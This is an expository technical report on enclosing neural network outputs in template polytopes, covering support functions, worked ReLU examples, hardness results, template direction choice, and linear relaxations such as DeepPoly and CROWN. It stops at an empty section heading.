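# Template polytopes for bounding the outputs of neural networks

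## What it means to enclose a network's outputs in a template polytope

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about everything a trained network can do on a given set of inputs. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, but the sets people worry about, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph, have infinitely many members, so a proof has to handle the whole set at once. A common way to do this is to find a simple shape that contains every output the network could produce from the set, then check whether the shape contains any bad outputs. If it doesn't, the network can't produce a bad output from those inputs. A template polytope is such a shape with flat faces. The user chooses the directions of the faces beforehand and then only has to compute one number per face, which is how far out the face has to sit.

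The field's yearly competition gives a fair idea of the problems people work on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The property might concern one image of a handwritten digit in which each pixel may change by up to ε. The networks vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Another benchmark uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks let all 150,528 pixel values change at once. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

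### Networks, input sets and margins

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ, and applies an activation function σ. The most common activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits it. For any fixed pattern of ReLUs on and off, the network's function f is a linear map plus a constant, but bounding the outputs is hard because there are so many possible patterns.

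The input set X is usually a box. For an image x₀, the box contains every x whose pixel values are each within ε of the corresponding values in x₀. For a controller, it gives a range for each measured quantity, such as the distance to another aircraft. The output set Y = f(X) contains every output the network produces on X. Control engineers call Y the reachable set.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that proving full correctness is hopeless for most networks. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, for example, which is why people trained a network to do it. One can instead try to use Y to prove robustness, which only requires that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. A classifier gives one score per class and picks the class with the largest score, so if i is the right class for x₀, the network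 is locally robust on X when yᵢ > yⱼ for every other class j and every x in X. The difference yᵢ − yⱼ is called the margin against class j, so robustness means that every margin is positive throughout X. Many classifiers finish with a softmax, which rescales the scores into probabilities, but it can be ignored here because it preserves their order. The ACAS Xu networks choose the smallest output instead of the largest, so for them the signs are swapped.

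### Faces, offsets and the support function

A face is an inequality c·y ≤ d, where the vector c is its direction and the number d is its offset. Raising d slides the face outwards without turning it. A template is a list of directions c₁, …, cₖ that the user chooses before computing any bounds, and the template polytope is the set of points y with cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ for every i. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names the two most familiar cases, rectangles and octagons. A rectangle, or box, template bounds each coordinate separately, and an octagon template also bounds sums and differences of pairs of coordinates. Strictly speaking, a polytope is bounded, so the template must have enough directions to close the shape.

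How far out does a face have to sit? The answer is the support function of the output set,

ρ(c) = sup { c·f(x) : x ∈ X },

the largest value that c·y takes on Y. This apparatus is older than its use on neural networks. Gurung, Deka and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems*, use the same definitions to track systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The fact that makes it useful has a two-line proof:

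Suppose d ≥ ρ(c), and let y = f(x) be any output with x in X. Then c·y ≤ ρ(c) ≤ d, so y satisfies the face's inequality.

If d ≥ ρ(c) for every direction c in the template, all of Y lies inside the polytope. If d < ρ(c) for some direction, then some output lies beyond that face, by the definition of a supremum. So ρ(c) is the smallest valid offset. When every offset equals ρ(c), each face touches Y, and *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) calls such an enclosure tight in this sense.

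Practitioners use the inequality in the first line. They don't need to know ρ(c), because any number that is provably at least as large will do. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) builds its output enclosures from such upper bounds. An enclosure is sound if it contains every possible output. If an offset is larger than necessary, the enclosure may be too loose to prove a true property. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for verification tools as a whole. A sound tool reports that a property holds only if it does, and a complete tool also never returns "unknown".

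Robustness against class j can be checked using the direction c with +1 in position j, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then c·y = yⱼ − yᵢ, which is the negative of the margin, so an offset d guarantees a margin of at least −d, and a negative offset proves that class j never outscores class i. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such faces. The region they define is unbounded, because adding the same amount to all ten scores changes no margin, but robustness doesn't require a bounded region. A full enclosure becomes necessary when the outputs drive another system, such as a vehicle whose next position is the controller's next input. If the requirement is a list of safety limits a·y ≤ b, Khalife and colleagues compute an offset in each direction a and compare it with b.

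Finding the offset of a slanted face is the same kind of problem as bounding a single coordinate. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by c gives a network whose only output is c·y, and the offset is an upper bound on that output.

### A network small enough to draw

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 and y₂ = h₁ − h₂

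Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. This is the box with ε = 1 around the point (0, 0). At that point the network outputs (0.5, 0), so it predicts class 1. Local robustness on the box means that y₁ > y₂ at every point in it.

To find the exact output set, let s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. Then |s| + |t| = 2·max(|x₁|, |x₂|) ≤ 2. Since h₁ ≤ |s| and h₂ ≤ |t|, the hidden values are nonnegative and satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Every such pair occurs when x₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and x₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2, so the hidden values fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has area 2. The last layer maps these corners to (0.5, 0), (2.5, 2) and (2.5, −2) and doubles areas, so the output set is the triangle with these new corners and has area 4.

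The two diagonals cut the input square into four quarters, one for each pattern of ReLUs on and off. The network maps the quarter with both ReLUs on to the whole output triangle, the two quarters with one ReLU on to the two slanted edges, and the quarter with both off to the single corner (0.5, 0). Exact reachability algorithms also compute the output set piece by piece. In the one that *NNV* (2020) describes, each ReLU can split a polyhedron into two, so the exact result is usually a union of polyhedra. Here the union is just the triangle, because it contains the other three pieces.

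Now enclose the triangle in a box. The tightest one has y₁ between 0.5 and 2.5 and y₂ between −2 and 2, with area 8. It includes the corner (0.5, 2), where y₁ − y₂ = −1.5. No input produces that output, or anything near it, but the four numbers that describe the box do not rule it out, so the box is no use for proving y₁ > y₂. A face in the direction of the margin settles the question at once. Subtracting the two output formulas gives

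y₁ − y₂ = (h₁ + h₂ + 0.5) − (h₁ − h₂) = 2h₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0.5,

because h₂ is never negative. In the notation above, the direction is c = (−1, 1) and the offset is −0.5. The network is robust on this box with a margin of 0.5, and the bound is exact, since the margin equals 0.5 all along the edge from (0.5, 0) to (2.5, 2).

### Samples from below, relaxations from above

Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a larger network, so a computer has to calculate the offset. Of the two easy methods, one underestimates the offset and the other overestimates it.

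Running the network on a single input x gives a lower bound, c·f(x), on ρ(c). For example, the direction c = (1, 0) corresponds to the upper bound on y₁. The input (0.9, 0.1) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.8, hence y₁ = 2.3, so the offset in this direction must be at least 2.3. More samples can raise this lower bound, but they can't establish an upper bound on ρ(c).

A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the true set of possible values with a larger set on which the maximum is easier to find. The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The crudest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron layer by layer, ignoring how the neurons depend on one another. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 2], and y₁ can be at most 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. The true maximum is 2.5. The bound is higher because it adds the maxima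 of h₁ and h₂, but h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1). Together, the sample and the interval bound imply that ρ lies between 2.3 and 4.5.

How quickly random samples approach the true bound depends heavily on the direction. The output y₁ reaches 2.5 only where x₁ = 1, an edge of the input square that a uniformly random point hits with probability zero, so random samples always fall short of 2.5. The smallest margin occurs wherever x₁ ≤ x₂, which is half of the square, so a handful of random points will almost certainly include one that attains it. Someone who sees only the samples can't tell which case applies.

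For a yes-or-no property, this gives three outcomes. A sample beyond the limit is a counterexample and refutes the property. An upper bound within the limit proves it. If the samples stay within the limit but the bound lies beyond it, the question remains open until a harder search or a tighter bound settles it. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the property holds. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of synthetic tasks, some of which have deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks (searches that follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer) struggle to find. If a tool declares one of these properties proven, the hidden counterexample shows that the tool is wrong. Khalife and colleagues, who fit quadratic bounds on activation functions to sampled points, likewise treat a fitted bound as only a candidate until a separate proof covers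 the whole domain.

Such proofs may not hold for the running software, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while a computer evaluates the network in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues had to write a special rule for counterexamples that violate a property only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ when a reference program runs them. Rounding won't invalidate a proof with a margin of 0.5 in a network with two hidden neurons, but it could invalidate one with a margin of 10⁻⁵ in a deep network.

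### Why exact offsets are hard to compute

Computing ρ(c) exactly, instead of bracketing it, would be a linear program if the network had no ReLUs. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that checking linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of such a network takes polynomial time. With ReLUs, one can solve a linear program for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Two hidden neurons have four patterns, and 300 have up to 2³⁰⁰. Many of those never occur, but no known method avoids the exponential growth in general.

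There is good reason to think that none exists. Computing the offset of a single face exactly is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of search problems on which decades of effort have failed. Bollig gives the full proof for the reachability question by translating logical formulas into networks, but the shortest argument is a remark by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. It starts from MAX-CUT, a classic NP-hard problem: divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each node i an input xᵢ in [0, 1], and for each edge between i and j add two hidden neurons,

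ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The network outputs the sum over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, this sum is a convex function of any one xᵢ, so moving xᵢ to at least one of its endpoints, 0 or 1, does not lower the sum. Repeating this for each input shows that the sum reaches its maximum at a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Such a point divides the vertices into two groups, and the sum there is the number of edges between them. The largest output of this network, which has one hidden layer, is therefore the size of the maximum cut.

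Three nodes joined in a triangle are enough to show the effect on bounds. Any division into two groups leaves at least two of the nodes together, so at most two edges cross between the groups and the true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic lets each of the six neurons reach 1 and returns a bound of 6. Accounting for the fact that the two neurons on an edge are never on together lowers the bound only to 3.

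Deciding whether a network's output stays within a limit τ is coNP-complete (as hard as refuting logical formulas) even with a single input between 0 and 1 and no layer wider than four neurons, according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating the maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also show that plain enumeration of the network's linear pieces, which takes time roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers of n neurons and d inputs, is essentially the best possible method under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

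Soltanalian's own theorem addresses the possibility that the hard networks have weights aligned too precisely to occur in practice. It shows that even with independent random noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. The competition is evidence that many of them aren't, at least at moderate size. Its 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from upper bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem into parts wherever those are too loose. The hardness results rule out a fast method that finds exact offsets for all networks, but exact offsets may still be found for particular ones. In practice, most offsets are upper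 bounds with some slack.

### Shape error and bounding error

An enclosure can therefore be too large for two reasons. The template may lack a direction needed to fit the output set tightly, which leaves the polytope too large even if every offset is exact. This excess is the shape error. The computation may also place a face further out than necessary, and the difference d − ρ(c) is that face's bounding error.

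The small network makes it easy to compare two templates, the box and the octagon, and two ways of computing the offsets, exactly and with interval arithmetic. For the octagon's slanted faces, interval arithmetic uses the combined formulas y₁ − y₂ = 2h₂ + 0.5 and y₁ + y₂ = 2h₁ + 0.5, with h₁ and h₂ each in [0, 2].

| Template | Offsets | Area | Upper limit on y₁ | Guaranteed y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
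| Box | interval arithmetic | 16 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Box | exact | 8 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Octagon | interval arithmetic | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Octagon | exact | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the output triangle itself. Each of the two repairs halves the box's area of 16, but they help prove different properties. Exact offsets on the box don't help prove y₁ > y₂, because the two faces that matter, y₁ ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 2, were already exact under interval arithmetic. The box's lower bound of −1.5 on y₁ − y₂ is therefore due entirely to its shape, and adding one more direction fixes the problem even with the bounds that take the least computation. The octagon's extra directions don't help prove y₁ ≤ 3, because the octagon still contains the corner (4.5, 0). That proof needs a tighter upper bound on y₁, a direction the box already has.

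Interval arithmetic proves the margin of 0.5 only because we subtract the outputs before bounding them, which cancels h₁. Bounding y₁ and y₂ separately and then subtracting gives −1.5, the same bound as the box. This is a good reason to choose the direction of a face before computing any bounds.

Larger networks have a further source of slack that the triangle doesn't show, because a template polytope is convex and output sets often aren't. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that evaluating the support function in finitely many directions gives an outer approximation of the convex hull of the output set, so a dent or hole in the set stays filled however many faces the polytope has. This does no harm for margins, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. It can matter in control, where an obstacle may lie in the dent or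 hole.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) organise their method around the same division in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*. They first choose the directions, using the network's weights and the shape of its activation functions, and then tighten the offsets by branch and bound, which splits the input set into parts and bounds each part. A property such as a margin already fixes the direction of its face, but enclosing the whole output set requires choosing the directions, starting with how many faces the available computation allows.

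## How many faces an enclosure needs and which directions they should face

A polyhedron whose faces may point anywhere can follow a set more closely than one whose face directions are fixed, but people fix the directions to save computation. The idea comes from program analysis, where researchers look for inequalities between a program's variables that hold on every run. General polyhedra can be used to find these inequalities, but the worst-case time and memory grow exponentially. In *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming*, Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna (2005) had the user specify the directions at the start, so that the analysis only updates the offsets.

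Each step of the analysis is then either a comparison of numbers or a linear program. If the current set is Ax ≤ b, the smallest valid offset for a template direction c is the maximum of c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, which is one linear program. Solving it also gives weights λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ = c that prove the bound. Adding up the rows of Ax ≤ b with any such weights gives c·x ≤ b·λ, so b·λ is a valid offset, and the best choice of λ gives the smallest one. Taking the larger offset in each direction encloses two template polytopes in a third. The number of linear programs grows only polynomially with the size of the analyzed program and the template. One test program with 52 variables and 1,133 directions required 216,600 linear programs, which took about seven minutes on the computers of the time.

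Boxes and octagons are special cases of template polytopes. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* (Miné, 2007) uses constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In n dimensions, an octagon template has 2n faces for the single coordinates and four for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, for a total of 2n². Because each constraint involves at most two variables, the analysis doesn't need linear programming. For example, x − y ≤ 1 and y − z ≤ 2 imply x − z ≤ 3, so tightening the offsets against one another resembles finding shortest paths in a graph. Miné's algorithms use memory proportional to n² and time proportional to n³. Allowing coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 on any number of variables would give 3ⁿ − 1 directions. With ten variables, that is 59,048 directions, compared with 200 for the octagon and 20 for the box.

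### Finding directions that help

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest taking directions from the program's own conditions and from the property to be proved, then adding boxes or octagons. These often aren't enough, even for a very simple property. Take a program that starts with x = y = 0 and repeatedly applies one of two updates:

- x becomes x + 2y and y becomes 1 − y
- x becomes x + 1 and y becomes y + 2

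The variable x never goes negative, but x ≥ 0 alone isn't enough to prove this, because the first update replaces x with x + 2y, which is negative if y is low enough. Adding x + 2y ≥ 0 to the template makes the proof work. After the first update, the new x equals the old x + 2y, and the new x + 2y equals the old x + 2, so both inequalities still hold. The second update only increases both quantities. In general, if an update replaces x with Ax + b, a bound in direction c after the update requires a bound in direction Aᵀc before it.

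The same calculation applies to the small network with the triangular output set, whose margin face has direction (−1, 1) on the outputs. Pulling this direction back through the last layer gives (0, −2) on the hidden values, so the margin face needs only a lower bound on h₂, which a box around the hidden values already provides. Going back another layer is harder because the ReLU isn't linear, so no single matrix A represents it.

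*Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2017) derives template directions from failed proofs about hybrid automata, which are systems that switch between several modes of continuous motion. Its tool can start with an empty template. The resulting enclosure is very loose, so there is usually a path of modes that appears to reach a bad state. The tool then solves a convex optimisation problem to determine whether the real system can follow that path. If it can't, the solution gives a half-space for each mode along the path, and together these half-spaces rule the path out. The tool adds their outward directions to the template and tries again. The new directions also rule out every other false alarm with the same sequence of modes, however long the system stays in each one.

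On a model of a clock synchronisation protocol with 17 components, the tool proved safety with 578 directions in about four minutes. An octagon template, with 27,774 directions, timed out after 24 hours. The octagon did better on a deliberately unsafe version, finding a real violation in under two minutes, while the tool that started with no directions took 29 minutes. A large template can therefore avoid many rounds of false alarms when the system has a bug, but its size can make a safety proof impractical.

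The method of Bogomolov and colleagues relies on convexity, because a half-space can separate two convex sets but may be unable to separate non-convex ones. They expect systems with non-convex reachable regions to require stronger techniques, and ReLU networks can produce such regions. Neural network tools choose directions in other ways. ReachLipBnB applies principal component analysis to sampled outputs, while Entesari and Fazlyab use the network's weights.

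### The price of a curved set

Even when every offset is exact, a polygon enclosing a disc overshoots it, because the polygon has faces in only finitely many directions. If a regular polygon has k faces that all touch a disc of radius 1, its corners lie at distance 1/cos(π/k) from the centre. They overshoot the disc by 0.414 with 4 faces, 0.082 with 8 and 0.020 with 16. For large k the overshoot is about π²/(2k²), so doubling the number of faces cuts it to roughly a quarter. Reducing the overshoot to 0.001 takes 71 faces.

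In higher dimensions the number of faces grows much faster. Suppose a polytope contains the unit ball in n dimensions and stays within distance 1 + ε of the centre. For any unit vector u, a point just beyond (1 + ε)u is outside the polytope, so it violates the inequality c·y ≤ d of some face, where c has length 1. Because the polytope contains the ball, d ≥ 1, which gives c·u ≥ 1/(1 + ε). The angle between u and c is therefore at most about √(2ε) when ε is small.

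If a polytope encloses a unit ball in n dimensions and stays within a small distance ε of it, every point on the sphere must lie within an angle on the order of √ε of some face's direction. The caps of that angle around the face directions must therefore cover the sphere. Each cap covers a fraction of the sphere proportional to ε^((n−1)/2), so the polytope needs on the order of ε^(−(n−1)/2) faces. An efficient covering achieves this rate, up to a factor that depends on n. The same rate holds for other smooth convex sets that curve in every direction, because a flat face stays within ε of such a surface only over a patch about √ε wide.

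For a fixed error of 0.1, dividing the area of the sphere by the area of one cap gives a lower limit on the number of faces. The table compares it with the two standard templates, with every face touching the ball:

| Dimensions | Box faces | Box overshoot | Octagon faces | Octagon overshoot | Faces needed for overshoot 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 8 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.73 | 18 | 0.22 | at least 22 |
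| 5 | 10 | 1.24 | 50 | 0.58 | at least 167 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.16 | 200 | 1.24 | over 18,900 |

In two dimensions the octagon is a good approximation to a disc. In ten dimensions it has ten times as many faces as the box, but its farthest corner is more than twice the ball's radius from the centre. From three dimensions up, the farthest corner is √(n/2) times the radius from the centre for the octagon and √n times for the box, so the extra faces reduce this distance by at most a factor of √2.

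The ball is a hard case, and a ReLU network's outputs may be much easier to enclose. On a box of inputs, the outputs form a union of finitely many polytopes, so their convex hull is also a polytope and some finite template fits it exactly. The triangle in the small example needs three faces, all of which are in the octagon template. However, the convex hull of a large network's outputs can have an enormous number of faces, and these need not match the directions of a standard template.

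### Nine faces for ten classes

Robustness proofs avoid this growth because they don't need the shape of the output set. For a ten-class network, the safe region is the intersection of nine half-spaces, one for each wrong class. The output set lies in the safe region exactly when it lies in all nine half-spaces, so nine exact margin offsets are enough to decide robustness, with no error from the template's shape. An octagon template in ten dimensions includes these nine faces among its 200, and the other 191 don't affect the result.

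Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, save work in the same way when checking linear systems that evolve over time. They evaluate the reachable set in one direction per face of the safe region, and suggest template polyhedra for regions not given as a list of half-spaces. Their algorithm also takes the largest time step that still proves safety, backtracking when the enclosure touches the unsafe region. However, the results are useless if the property changes. Nine margin offsets have a similar limitation. For instance, they don't bound the gap between the second and third classes. Bounding every ordered pair of classes would take 90 directions.

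### When a fuller enclosure pays for itself

More faces help when another calculation will start from the enclosure, because any slack then becomes part of the next input set and can grow with every step. Bogomolov and colleagues call this the wrapping effect, and give the example of a box that turns slightly before the analysis encloses it in a new box. If a square turns by 10 degrees, the new box has sides 1.158 times as long. After nine such steps, the real square has turned by 90 degrees and occupies its original position, but the computed box has 14 times its area. Adding directions slows this growth, as does carrying a more flexible shape from step to step, such as an octatope (a linear image of an octagon).

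Another reason is to reuse part of a proof. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, store boxes around the values at a hidden layer. They call each stored box a template, although in this report the word means a list of directions. Once a verifier has proved that every point in a box leads to the right class, it can stop early on any other input set whose enclosure at that layer fits inside the box. This is sound because the enclosure contains every hidden value the new inputs can produce, and the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network classifies those values correctly. If the enclosure doesn't fit, the verifier continues as usual, so the failed check takes extra time but doesn't prevent a proof.

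The enclosure of one input set can fit inside the enclosure of another even when neither input set contains the other. Fischer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared changing every pixel by up to 0.1 with changing a 2×2 patch of pixels arbitrarily. In a small network, the enclosure for the patch lay inside the enclosure for the small changes in 61% of cases at the first layer and 83% by the fifth. They suggest that this happens because enclosures become looser with depth and because networks tend to bring similar images closer together. The first cause would mean that sharing works partly because the bounds are poor.

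To build a stored box, the method searches for the largest change to all pixels that the verifier can still prove safe, then encloses the resulting hidden values in a box. The box is looser than the zonotope it replaces (a zonotope is a cube after a linear map and a shift), so the proof may now fail. If it does, the method shrinks the box until the proof succeeds again. The method uses a box because checking whether a shape fits inside one takes only two comparisons per neuron once the shape's outer bounds are known, while the same check against a general zonotope takes too much computation.

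An MNIST image has 729 positions for a 2×2 patch, so proving robustness against patches normally means repeating nearly the same work 729 times. With one stored box at each of two layers, 94.1% of the patches matched a stored box, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Dividing the image into quarters and storing boxes for each quarter raised the match rate only to 95.0%, and the time rose to 3.49 seconds, longer than without sharing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only about a third of the patches matched and the gains were smaller. For small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness, sharing made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast.

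Enclosures can also be used to monitor a network while it is running. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) is meant to detect inputs from classes that were not in the training data, such as a handwritten 7 given to a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4. For each known class, the method records the hidden values that correctly classified training images produce, groups them into clusters and puts the tightest box around each cluster. The monitor rejects a prediction if the new image's hidden values fall outside all the boxes for the predicted class.

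These boxes contain all the recorded values, but the values from an ordinary new image can fall slightly outside, so the boxes aren't sound enclosures. A tighter shape is therefore not always better. Octagons may catch more unfamiliar inputs, but they may also reject more familiar ones. In one MNIST experiment with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove the false alarms.

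The octagons also took more computation. On 40 neurons, the size of the MNIST network's last hidden layer, a box has 80 faces and an octagon has 3,200. Henzinger and colleagues report 121 seconds for octagons on one layer and 2 seconds for boxes on four, and the boxes detected more new classes and gave fewer false alarms. This supports using computation to cover more layers, but it doesn't show that boxes beat octagons on the same layers, because the number of layers changed along with the shape.

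### Beyond the convex hull

Adding faces can bring a template polytope closer to the convex hull of the outputs, but the polytope can never exclude any part of the hull, because any half-space that contains all the outputs also contains every line segment between them. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method for analyzing programs has the same limit, so it fails if a proof needs a non-convex set.

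A network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), can produce the outputs (x, |x|). The output set is a V, and its convex hull is the filled triangle between the arms. If the outputs are positions and there is an obstacle at (0, 0.9), no template polytope can prove that the system avoids it, because any convex shape that encloses the V also contains the triangle. Splitting the input range at zero solves this, since each half produces one straight arm, which an octagon template fits exactly.

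Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Halving every range once turns a box with five inputs into 32 boxes, and halving them again gives 1,024. The time can rise steeply even when only one parameter is split. When Fischer and colleagues increased the number of pieces of a rotation range from 4 to 10, the share of images they could verify rose from 73% to 95%, but the time without proof sharing rose from 3.06 to 38.50 seconds. Splitting helped because a smaller range of angles allows a tighter enclosure of the rotated images. The convex hull wasn't the obstacle, since it doesn't worsen the margins.

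The alternative is to use a curved enclosure. An ordinary zonotope consists of the points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, where c is a centre, the gᵢ are fixed vectors, and each factor αᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can represent the parabola formed by the points (α, α²) exactly, whereas any convex enclosure of that curve must also contain points above it. To pass a polynomial zonotope through a sigmoid or another smooth activation function, a program replaces the function with a polynomial and adds a bound r on the largest error over the whole range.

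The choice of polynomial can greatly change r. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares the usual Taylor polynomial, which matches the function closely at one point, with Chebyshev interpolation, which fits it across an interval. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is smooth for all real x but becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±πi. A Taylor series centred at zero therefore converges only within distance π, so on the interval [−4, 4] higher degrees make it worse. Its largest error is 2.1 at degree 8, more than the sigmoid's entire range, and 700 at degree 32. The Chebyshev errors at those degrees are 0.0018 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

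Xie and Alanwar prove that this contrast holds for all functions whose nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles off the real line. If the poles lie at distance d from the centre, a Taylor polynomial of any degree is reliable only within that distance, while a Chebyshev polynomial can cover any width with a degree that grows roughly in proportion to the width. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. For one two-dimensional rational function, a degree-10 Chebyshev enclosure had 1.17 times the area of the true output set, while the Taylor enclosure was 4.6 × 10¹¹ times too large. Xie and Alanwar also certified an MNIST classifier against brightness and contrast changes for which interval arithmetic could certify nothing.

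Offsets are harder to compute for a curved enclosure. For an ordinary zonotope, the exact offset in direction v is v·c + |v·g₁| + … + |v·gₚ|. For a polynomial zonotope, it is the maximum of a polynomial over a cube, and finding that maximum includes the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT as a special case even at degree 2. If each node i of a graph has a factor αᵢ in [−1, 1], the sum of (1 − αᵢαⱼ)/2 over the edges is linear in each factor separately, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where it equals the number of edges between nodes at +1 and nodes at −1. In practice, checking a property on a polynomial zonotope therefore still relies on an upper bound in the property's direction, and that bound may be loose.

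## Bounding each face with linear relaxations: DeepPoly, CROWN and robustness margins

The quickest way to get a useful offset for a large network is to bound every ReLU above and below by straight lines. Any output direction then has an upper bound that is linear in the inputs, and its maximum over a box can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Interval arithmetic is faster still, but a linear relaxation carries a formula backwards from the face to the inputs, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced one well-known version, DeepPoly. Another, CROWN, dates from 2018, and its descendant α,β-CROWN won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026.

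### From a face back to the inputs

The computation begins by folding the direction c into the last layer. If that layer is y = Wz + b, then c·y = v·z + k, where v = Wᵀc and k = c·b. This is a linear formula in the last hidden layer's values z, and the algorithm rewrites it one layer at a time:

1. Look up the range [l, u] of each neuron's input a, the number that enters its ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always outputs a. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. Either way, the replacement is exact.
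2. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and two lines bracket it: αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Where the neuron has a positive coefficient in v, substitute the upper line. Where the coefficient is negative, substitute the lower line, since multiplying by a negative number turns a lower bound into an upper one.
3. Each a is a linear formula in the previous layer's values. Insert it and collect terms to get a new v and a new k.
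4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is an inequality c·f(x) ≤ v·x + k that holds for every x in X. If X is a box with centre x₀ in which each input can move by up to ε, the right-hand side is at most v·x₀ + ε(|v₁| + … + |vₙ|) + k, which is the offset.

The offset is sound because the ReLU's graph lies between the two lines over [l, u]. The upper line joins the graph's two endpoints, and the graph is convex, so it never rises above that line. The lower line never rises above the graph because αa is at most 0 when a is negative and at most a when a is positive. Each substitution can therefore raise the bound but never push it below a value the network reaches.

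In the small network from the earlier sections, both hidden neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so the upper line is 0.5a + 1. The output y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 has two positive coefficients, which gives

y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 + 0.5 = x₁ + 2.5 ≤ 3.5.

Interval arithmetic gave 4.5 and the true maximum is 2.5, so the new bound halves the error. The improvement comes from x₂ cancelling. The remaining error comes from inputs such as (1, 0), where each hidden neuron outputs 1 but the upper line allows 1.5.

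The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU is a triangle with two lower edges, 0 and a, but the algorithm uses only one lower line. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both edges would double the number of formulas at every unstable neuron whose lower bound enters the substitution, so p such neurons would produce 2ᵖ. A linear program can use the whole triangle without listing the combinations, but solving one for every neuron takes far longer than a backward pass.

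Other activation functions need their own bounding lines. For a sigmoid, Singh and colleagues use the chord between the endpoints as the lower bound if the curve is concave over the interval, and as the upper bound if it is convex. Every other bound is a line through one endpoint, with the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints. To keep rounding errors from invalidating the proof, they store each coefficient as a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up.

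### Where the neuron ranges come from

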